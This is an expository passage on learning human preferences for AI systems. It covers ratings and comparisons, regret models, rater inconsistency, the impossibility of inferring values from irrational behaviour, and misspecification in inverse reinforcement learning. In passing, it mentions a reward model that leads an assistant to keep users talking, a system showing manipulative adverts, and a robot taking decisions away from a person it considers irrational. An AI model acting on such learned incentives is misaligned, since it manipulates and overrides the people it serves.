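A numerical rating seems to solve these problems, because it gives an amount as well as an order. The difficulty is that people use scales differently. A simple model of a rating is

rating = a + b × r + error,

where a is how generous the person is and b is how widely they spread their ratings. Suppose Ana gives most dinners four stars, while her nephew gives most of them two. If she rates only the soup and he rates only the curry, the soup will have the higher average even if both of them like curry better.

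In a comparison, one person judges both items at the same moment, so that person's standard, *a*, cancels out. A developer can also remove *a* from ratings by subtracting each person's average, if everyone rates a similar mix of items. That correction doesn't help if Ana's standard changes, as it might after a run of bad dinners.

Comparisons lose information that ratings keep. If the robot burns both the soup and the omelette, Ana can still say which is less bad, but her choice will look the same as a choice between two good dinners. If she gave each dish one star, the robot could learn that both were bad and start again. Ratings can also be used to compare dishes that nobody compared directly, although the developer then has to assume that a step from one star to two means as much as a step from four to five.

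Ratings and comparisons can rank the same items differently. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B a higher number. If Ana chooses soup over an omelette and then gives the omelette more stars, a single reward function can fit both answers only by treating one as an error. A developer can at least measure how often this happens by collecting both kinds of answer for some of the same items.

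### What people judge when they compare behaviour

A written answer is complete, but a short clip of a robot usually stops partway through a task. Suppose Ana's robot is carrying soup to the table and loses one point for each step because the soup is getting cold. One clip shows two steps towards the table and another shows two steps away from it, so both have a total reward of −2. Standard RLHF assumes that people compare these totals, so it predicts that Ana will choose each clip half the time, but she will almost certainly prefer the one in which the soup gets closer to the table.

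Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. For a clip of several steps,

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where Q*(s, a) is the long-run value of the action the robot took, assuming that it acts perfectly afterwards, and V*(s) is the value of the best action it could have taken. Each step away from the table has a regret of 2, one point for the step and one for the step needed to undo it. The clips have regrets of 4 and 0, and putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives Ana a 98 percent chance of preferring the soup to come closer.

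The readings also lead to different judgments when luck affects the outcome. If a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, a person judging by results would approve of it because the total reward is high. A person judging by regret would not, because buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

To find out which reading fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move had a small cost. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these judgements better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. Those losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 percent,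 so neither model predicted individual judgements well. The regret model led to near-perfect driving more often when there were few judgements to learn from, but both models succeeded when there were many.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in the clip, at least in a game whose rewards they have just learned. It is weaker evidence that they calculate regret, because calculating regret requires knowing the best move, which was hard to find in this game even though bad moves were easy to spot.

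#### Assuming the wrong reading

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the developer assumes that they judge by total reward, the reward model learns the advantage of each action instead of its reward. Advantage is regret with the sign reversed, so the best action scores 0 and worse ones score less. A robot that treats these scores as rewards will still behave perfectly if the best score in every situation is exactly 0. It may also learn faster, because each score already reflects what happens later.

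The problem arises because comparisons don't determine what constant is added to the score of every step. A step towards the table should score 0 and a step away −2, but if every clip has the same number of steps, scores of 1.5 and −0.5 fit the judgements equally well. The robot then gains a point each time it steps away and back, so it will pace back and forth forever instead of delivering the soup. A negative constant can make a robot end a task that it should continue.

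In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the robot could gain points by moving in a loop and whether the best behaviour was to finish the task. They recommend adding clips that continue past the end of a task, where every further step earns nothing. In their simulations, this moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

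For two complete answers to one question, the two readings make the same predictions, because V* is the same for both answers and cancels out. But under the total-reward reading the score covers only the answer itself, while under the regret reading it also includes the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. For example, a rater might prefer a clarifying question to a guess because the question leads to a better answer later. If a developer adds up the scores over a whole conversation, the open constant becomes a problem again, because a positive constant would reward the assistant for keeping the user talking.

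Developers can also try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained players of the van game to compare clips by total reward or by regret, and each group's judgements moved towards the method it had learned. When players then judged a different game, only the training in total reward still had a clear effect, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. Untrained players' judgements were already close to the regret model.

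Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The researchers asked one group which path they preferred, another which path had "better immediate outcomes" and a third which path reflected "better decision-making". With nine people in each group, only the wording about outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. A rater who wants to teach the system a rule may choose an answer she wouldn't want for herself.

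### Whether an answer expresses a preference

Even when the question is clear, a vote of 75 percent for answer A could have several explanations. The table shows how often people would repeat their choice under each explanation, if they didn't remember their first answer.

| How people choose | Share choosing A | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it three times in four | 75% | 62.5% |
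| Three quarters always choose A and the rest always choose B | 75% | 100% |
| Half always choose A and half answer at random | 75% | 75% |

The Bradley–Terry estimate is ln 3 in every case. In the last case, however, everyone who has an opinion prefers A, and the B votes are all guesses. If each person answers only once, the developer can't tell the cases apart.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should settle this question before they decide how to combine people's answers. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report. Later researchers found that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking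 ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change survey results.

Psychologists have found a different kind of instability, in which people construct a preference while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals are one example. Another is that people choose differently when told that 90 percent of patients survive than when told that 10 percent die. One explanation is that people have several relevant considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. The answer reflects something they care about, but a different wording could have brought out something else.

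Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a scale according to how much they reveal about a person's values.

| Type of answer | What it reveals about values | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | Nothing | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view while answering | Something, but it depends on the wording and context | Improve the question and interpret with care |
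| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the task or the item | Nothing, because the measurement failed | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, perhaps not yet a firm one | Most | Use for training and represent disagreement |

Researchers have proposed several ways to diagnose why a person's answers change. If someone changes her answer when the same question is repeated, she may have no real opinion on it, which is called a non-attitude. If she changes it only when the wording changes, she probably constructed her preference while answering. If she changes it when two answers swap places, that suggests she is answering carelessly. Developers can also check whether her answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

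#### Evidence from two sets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The same person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 percent of the PRISM pairs and 36 percent of the PluriHarms pairs.

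The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. It comes from 136 of 683 pairs, or 20 percent, but an appendix using the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933, or 55 percent. Also, in 70 of the 136 pairs the chatbot had given different answers, so different ratings could have been sensible.

The strongest cases are the 44 in which someone rated the same answer from the same model more than once. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. They judged the remaining case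 to be a genuine but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how common they are, because the sample includes only people who changed their minds. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about an item. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk came out as non-attitudes. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 might equally come from someone who likes the reply each time but has no idea what number a good "hello" deserves. She might still choose that reply over a rude one every time.

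The PluriHarms analysis tested how wording affects ratings, using three pairs of requests that asked for nearly the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of the paired ratings, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

Averaging over many raters doesn't always cancel such errors. It did in one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, where the mean ratings of the two versions were only 1.1 points apart, although 22 percent of people had changed their rating by more than 30 points. In the reactor pair, however, one wording scored 14.9 points higher on average. More raters would measure that gap more precisely without removing it.

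#### The case for stable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when people understand what they are judging, already have a view and can express it through the task. Many comparisons in which one answer is clearly better meet these conditions. A preference is more likely to be genuine if it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

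Their data support this. In the three reworded pairs, 71 percent of ratings stayed within 15 points. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, the figure was 89 percent. Most raters' ratings also varied less within a topic than they would have if shuffled.

They also accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning. They object to using one noise model for everything, since random answers and context-dependent answers should be treated differently. A critic could reply that a model with separate settings for each rater and item can distinguish the two. The table of 75 percent votes suggests that both sides are partly right, because such a model can work only if the developer has collected repeated answers.

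### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6 percent of cases, and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. If that is right, the choice of raters strongly affects what an AI system learns to refuse.

The second number is larger than the effect of removal because it is the gap in mean rating between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged requests to be more harmful, and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

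The paper reports the 18.6 percent figure alongside a simulation in which groups of five raters voted. Restricting the groups to the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, relative to groups drawn from all raters, and restricting them to the less consistent raters changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6 percent. Votes among five people also change by chance, so a fair test would compare these changes with those seen when the raters are split at random.

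A deeper problem is how the analysis measured inconsistency. It didn't use repeated items. It grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings.

A rater with stable preferences can still have a ratio near 1, which is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences. Suppose a theme contains five requests about knives, ranging from how to sharpen one to how to hurt somebody. A careful rater might score them 5, 20, 40, 70 and 100, and give the same scores again next week. If her ratings vary as much within the theme as they do elsewhere, her ratio is about 1. A rater who sees the word "knife" and scores all five at 100 without reading further has a ratio of 0. Raters who put a whole theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary, which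 may partly explain why raters who looked consistent were also stricter.

Even a good measure of inconsistency can't show why someone was inconsistent. Ana may want blunt criticism of her cooking on some days and encouragement on others because she values both honesty and kindness. If a developer removes everyone who feels torn, only raters with firm views will remain, and the reward model will treat the question as easier than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues' scale allows for preferences that are genuine but unsettled, which a filter based only on consistency would discard. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting produces a better reward model.

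Consistent raters can cause a different error if they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Suppose someone in Geneva asks where to get help for ageing parents who keep falling, and the reply wishes them well and suggests contacting local organisations but doesn't name any. The rater who values emotional support may score such a reply highly every time, while the one who wants something easy to act on may always score it poorly. Both would pass every test of consistency, and a developer could mistake their different readings of "helpful" for different values.

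To detect this, survey researchers look for questions that two groups answer differently despite agreeing on most related ones. Developers can also interview some raters about how they reached their scores. A simpler precaution is to ask separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and kind, then let the developer or the user decide how much each quality matters. Inattention is easier to screen for, but it doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues found some even among people who had passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and personality didn't predict who would be inconsistent either.

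### Checks to build into data collection

The cheapest check is to show people some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and preferably showing the repeats in a different session. If five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Someone who chooses at random between two answers will match 15 or more of 20 earlier choices only about 2 percent of the time, so 20 repeats are enough to identify most people who are guessing. A person who rates only 100 items would need a higher repeat rate, because 5 to 8 percent would give only 5 to 8 repeats. An "unsure" option also helps, because it lets people with no preference say so instead of guessing.

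Rewording takes more care because it can change the question. Someone can answer "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" differently without being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest preparing reworded versions of 10 to 15 percent of items and showing each version to different people, which needs no extra ratings. That design would have detected the change in the reactor pair, where the averages moved apart, but not in the software pair, where individuals' answers changed a lot while the averages hardly moved. To find cases like the software pair, some people have to see both versions, ideally days apart.

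The developer should also randomise which answer appears first and record the order. Suppose people choose A over B by 6 to 1 when A comes first, but only by 3 to 2 when it comes second. If coming first adds the same amount b to either answer's score, then

r(A) − r(B) + b = ln 6 and r(A) − r(B) − b = ln 1.5.

Averaging the two equations gives a difference of ln 3, or 1.1, and b is ln 2, or 0.7. If A had always come first, the developer would have estimated the difference as 1.8 and could not have known that more than a third of it came from the screen layout.

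## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

A developer who subtracts the effect of screen position from raters' choices assumes that nobody values an answer for coming first. Few people would object to this assumption, but the choices alone don't justify it, because they would look the same if raters did value whichever answer they read first.

Values and mistakes can be hard to tell apart. If Ana eats cake every evening, she may love it, or she may have a habit she would be better off without. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions without further assumptions.

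### Three explanations of the same choice

Suppose that the robot offers Ana cake or fruit every evening, and she always takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann explain such behaviour in two parts. A reward function R scores the desserts, and a planner p turns the scores into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how Ana makes decisions, including her reasoning, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit her policy π if

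p(R) = π.

They also assume that the robot already knows what Ana would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. At least three explanations still fit what she does.

| Explanation | What the planner does | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What the robot should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
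| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Indifferent person with a habit | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

No experiment can rule out the possibility that Ana hates cake and always chooses what is worst for her. If the robot offers fruit or yoghurt instead and she takes the yoghurt, she may like yoghurt better, or she may like it less and have chosen badly again. If she says that she loves cake, that is another action, and a perfectly irrational person would say whatever served her worst. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so watching her in several environments doesn't help, although it can reduce the ambiguity that remains when people are assumed to be rational.

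The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy, as the habit does. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her valuing burnt onions above everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

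The same gap appears when the robot uses probabilities. To work out how likely Ana's behaviour is under a given reward function, it has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The robot has to start with a probability P(p) for each planner, and it can't get these probabilities from the person's behaviour. Standard methods give all the probability to one planner, such as noisy rationality.

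The potential regret, meaning the reward lost by not following the best policy, is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the robot serves a single dessert. If it serves cake to someone who values cake at −1 and fruit at 1, it loses 2 points, the most it could lose. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point, and no other policy does better. Watching Ana eat cake for three months wouldn't improve this guarantee, because every reward function still fits what she did. But this is the worst case, and a robot with good reason to think Ana doesn't hate cake can expect to do much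 better.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure would lead the robot to useless ones.

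A program that describes a fitting planner and reward function can produce Ana's policy with one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But a programmer with that description can produce any row of the table by adding a few lines. For the habit, the planner returns the policy and ignores the rewards. For the rational person, the reward function gives a point to whatever the policy does. For the irrational person, the programmer adds minus signs.

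These three explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit, but they only restate what Ana does. The rational explanation, applied to her whole life, implies that she wanted even the results of her mistakes, such as every piece of toast she burnt.

Even if the robot finds a good account of Ana's values and biases, it can reverse both the reward function and the planner to get another account that fits equally well and is almost as short, but gives her the opposite values. The robot therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to give Ana what the original account says she likes or what it says she dislikes.

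Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account must be longer than the useless ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include the digits' effect on each price.

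People also disagree about which behaviour is biased. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles break a standard rule of rational choice. They disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An account of someone's values therefore depends on decisions about which choices count as mistakes, and different decisions could lead to a different account of the same behaviour.

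#### Where the argument is informal

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy has a complete proof, but the claims about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Ana is a single character. Switching languages changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as applying a planner or adding a minus sign take short programs. Most ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

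Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable account of a person's values and mistakes is longer than the simplest accounts that fit the same behaviour. A reasonable account is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has turned into a formula. Their evidence is indirect, since disagreement about the Allais paradox doesn't measure the length of a program. But the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the reasonable account were the shortest, an account that reversed both the person's values and how they pursue them would be nearly as short.

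Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the approach work. A penalty for slow programs doesn't count against the habit explanation, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three rows of the table, but it would still allow a mixture in which Ana acts from habit in half of all situations and as a perfect cake-lover in the rest.

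### Assumptions that could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which it can't get from behaviour. One such assumption, noisy rationality, rules out the cake-hater, but it also means that every regular habit counts as a preference. A weaker assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, also rules out the cake-hater but leaves open whether someone eats cake out of love or habit.

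Another possible source is people's judgement of one another. Most people who see a man pull a door marked "push" will conclude that he wants to get in. By the theorem, they can't have learned this from behaviour alone, so they must share some normative assumptions. A developer could collect many such judgements and train the robot to reproduce them.

This approach assumes that people agree often enough and that what they agree on is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A developer who asked only one group would build that group's outlook into the robot. If the judges all think that dessert is an indulgence, the robot will learn to treat Ana's cake as a lapse, even if she has thought about it and disagrees.

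A third approach treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy. Researchers could then work out which planner would have served our ancestors well and use it to interpret behaviour now. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also point out that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the goals that evolution selected for.

Data from inside the decision-maker would help more directly. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and has to call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She might call because she wants his money and, going by the odds, expects to win. She might also call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and, going by his confidence, expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same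 action.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the reader would have to trust that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no labelled variables, so a neuroscientist would need assumptions about which activity counts as a wish and which as an expectation.

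A robot that can influence people needs these assumptions even more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they like the product. The adverts may have given people a new preference or made them act against an old one, and the sales figures fit both explanations. Attributing behaviour to a faulty planner is also risky, because a robot that considers Ana irrational could satisfy her supposed preferences better by taking decisions away from her.

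### Modelling known biases

Some researchers write particular biases into the behavioural model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience.

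Suppose Ana sets out for a salad bar worth 10 points to her. On the way she passes a doughnut shop worth 4, three minutes before the salad bar. With k = 1 and time in minutes, the options look like this:

| Where Ana is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the salad | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes before the shop | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | 10 / 9 = 1.11 | Salad |
| At the shop door | 4 / 1 = 4 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | Doughnut |

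Ana's preference switches from salad to doughnuts on the way. This couldn't happen with a constant discount factor, because each minute of walking would raise the values of both foods by the same proportion. A naive planner doesn't foresee the switch and ends up with a doughnut, while a sophisticated planner does and takes a longer street to avoid the shop. A robot that assumed noisy rationality might infer from the doughnut that Ana prefers doughnuts to salad, or from the detour that she likes long walks.

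Evans and his colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate preferences, beliefs and biases together. They also asked people to infer preferences from the same choices. Like the model, these people attributed some choices to temptation or ignorance. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that people share normative assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right. In the model, the 10 points are what Ana values and the pull of the shop window is a bias. But someone could argue that Ana knows best what she wants when she can smell the doughnuts.

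Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of a bias matters. They used simulated people because researchers can't check an estimate of a real person's reward function against the true one, which nobody knows. They created biases by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation at a time. These biases included looking only a few steps ahead, overestimating the chance of good outcomes and minding losses more than enjoying gains. The simulated people acted in small random worlds with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, and a robot calculated the exact probability of each function from up to 30 of their moves.

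When the robot treated a biased person as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that the distant reward is worth little to her, the same error as with the shopper who noticed only one packet of peanuts.

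When the robot knew the bias, however, biased behaviour could reveal more than rational behaviour. This was true for at least one strength of every kind of bias except the one based on how people perceive gains and losses. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four, so her driving removed less than 1 percent of the robot's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her driving removed about half of the uncertainty.

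The robot often did better with an approximate model of the person's bias than by assuming noisy rationality. This was usually true when the model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and it was true even when the model had the wrong form of short-sightedness. But the robot needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. These results give developers a good reason to model known biases. They don't show how to discover which biases a real person has, because the researchers chose the bias in each simulation.

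### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner as well as the rewards. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. People recognise that she underestimated how long the paper would take. A robot that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

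Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues couldn't infer both a person's rewards and how she plans from her behavior alone. They assumed that she plans the same way in similar tasks, but this still allows the reversed explanation, in which she plans to get as little reward as possible in all of them. So they also assumed either that the robot knows her true rewards in some tasks or that she is close to rational.

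Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some people were rational, some were tempted by nearby rewards, some were short-sighted, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations, and the robot inferred the rewards by working backwards through the network. They then calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

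| What the robot assumed or learned | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that everyone is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed that everyone is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards with no rational start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption, as long as the robot had something to start from. But a neural network only approximates planning. When the person was rational, a robot with a nearly exact model of rational planning earned 98 percent, while the learned planners earned a little under 90. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. However, their results are more favorable to learning when the robot doesn't know what kind of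 person it is watching. The nearly exact model averaged only 72 percent across everyone, because it fell to about 9 percent for some of the noisy people.

Both added assumptions are hard to meet outside a simulation. A developer could know Ana's true rewards in some tasks by using games in which she is trying to win points, but her biases at chess may differ from those at dinner. The assumption that she is close to rational is most reasonable for tasks she does well, but those are the tasks where the robot has the fewest mistakes to correct.

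#### People who are still learning

People also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. If Ana has just discovered Korean food, some of her orders are experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can learn from someone in this position.

A person may make mistakes when ordering at a restaurant, but her average loss per meal, compared with always ordering the best dish for her, may shrink towards zero. A robot can then find her favourite dish by assuming that she likes best whatever she ordered last. Over time, this rule does almost as well as she does, but the robot can't learn how she ranks the other dishes. If she orders the same stew every night, she may like only the stew or like everything on the menu equally, because she loses nothing in either case.

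The robot can learn more if she chooses noisily according to her current estimates, and those estimates approach her true tastes. Suppose that in 100 meals she orders stew 70 times, noodles 20 times and pancakes 10 times. With β = 1, the robot estimates that stew is worth ln(70/20), or 1.25 points, more than noodles, and noodles 0.69 more than pancakes. Her early experiments distort these numbers less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit on the total error that depends on how fast she learns. It applies only if the robot knows β, and only once she has tried every dish. The result is purely mathematical, so it doesn't establish that people learn this way.

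### Why good predictions are not enough

In a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn developers against relying on predictive accuracy to choose between behavioural models. Machine learning is very good at predicting things that developers can observe and check, such as a person's next choice, but less reliable at finding things that nobody observes, such as the reward function behind that choice.

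If the behavioural model is correct, better predictions generally come with better estimates of the rewards. If the model is wrong, the best-fitting rewards are the ones that compensate for its errors in the available data. Suppose Ana eats soup on cold days and salad on hot ones, and the robot's model leaves out the weather. If she chooses soup 80 percent of the time in winter, the robot infers that soup is worth 1.4 points more than salad. If she chooses salad 80 percent of the time in summer, it infers that soup is worth 1.4 points less. Each estimate matches how often she chose each dish that season. More winter data would make the robot more confident in its winter estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong in summer.

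Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted people's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For rational people, the method with no rational start predicted 72 percent of moves, compared with 64 percent for the method with a rational start. Yet planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 percent of the possible reward, compared with 88.5 percent for the other method. Its planner and reward function could imitate the person when used together, but the reward function was almost useless with a different planner. A developer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore have chosen the one that inferred much worse rewards.

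We would catch the error about soup if we tested predictions in very different situations, as economists do when they compare a model with the results of a field experiment. We wouldn't catch a reversed explanation this way, because it predicts the same behaviour as the correct one in every situation.

### How wrong a behavioural model can be

Every behavioural model is wrong about people to some degree, so developers need to know how large the error can be before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data.

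A model that assumes perfect rationality allows for no mistakes. If the developer only wants to know which policies are best, a model that assumes noisy rationality can work even when Ana's choices don't follow the exponential formula, as long as she takes every action sometimes and, in each situation, takes the best action most often. This condition allows for many kinds of carelessness but not for temptation, because someone who usually gives in at the doughnut shop takes the worse action most often.

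If the developer also needs the correct ranking of all the other policies, the only acceptable error in the noisy-rationality model is a wrong value of β. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, it is a wrong noise level.

None of the three models guarantees the right best policies if the developer is wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that small errors like these would have small effects, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which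 the two functions are almost unrelated.

For example, suppose Ana doesn't care about the café on her Saturday walks and her discount factor is 0.91, but the developer assumes 0.9. The developer could infer a reward function that gives 900 points for entering the café and takes away 1,000 for leaving one step later. This fits her behaviour because the two cancel at 0.9. At her real discount factor, the later loss is equivalent to losing 910 points on entering, so under this function she would give up 10 points to avoid the café. The developer is unlikely to know the discount factor this precisely, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. If people discount hyperbolically, no single factor is right.

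Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be as damaging. When β = 1, Ana chooses soup over omelette 50.25 percent of the time if soup is worth 0.01 points more to her, and 49.75 percent of the time if it is worth 0.01 points less. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking. The mistake matters very little to her, because she values the two dishes almost equally. But the distance that Skalse and Abate use ignores the scale of the rewards, so this reversal counts as much as any other.

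These worst cases are consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model of a person's bias is often good enough. In their small random worlds, each of three unknown rewards could take only four values, so there could be no hidden gains or losses of a thousand points. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might remove some of the worst cases, provided the person's true reward function lies within the limits.

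### Welfare without a hidden reward function

Economists faced the same problem when psychologists showed that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking options by welfare without first explaining how people make their choices. They separate the options on the menu from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the options or the time of day. These conditions may change what a person chooses, but the analyst doesn't count them as part of what the person gets.

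In Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Suppose Ana takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, but never takes liver when she can have either. Cake and fruit both rank above liver, and neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel proved that this ranking has no cycles, so every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option ranks above.

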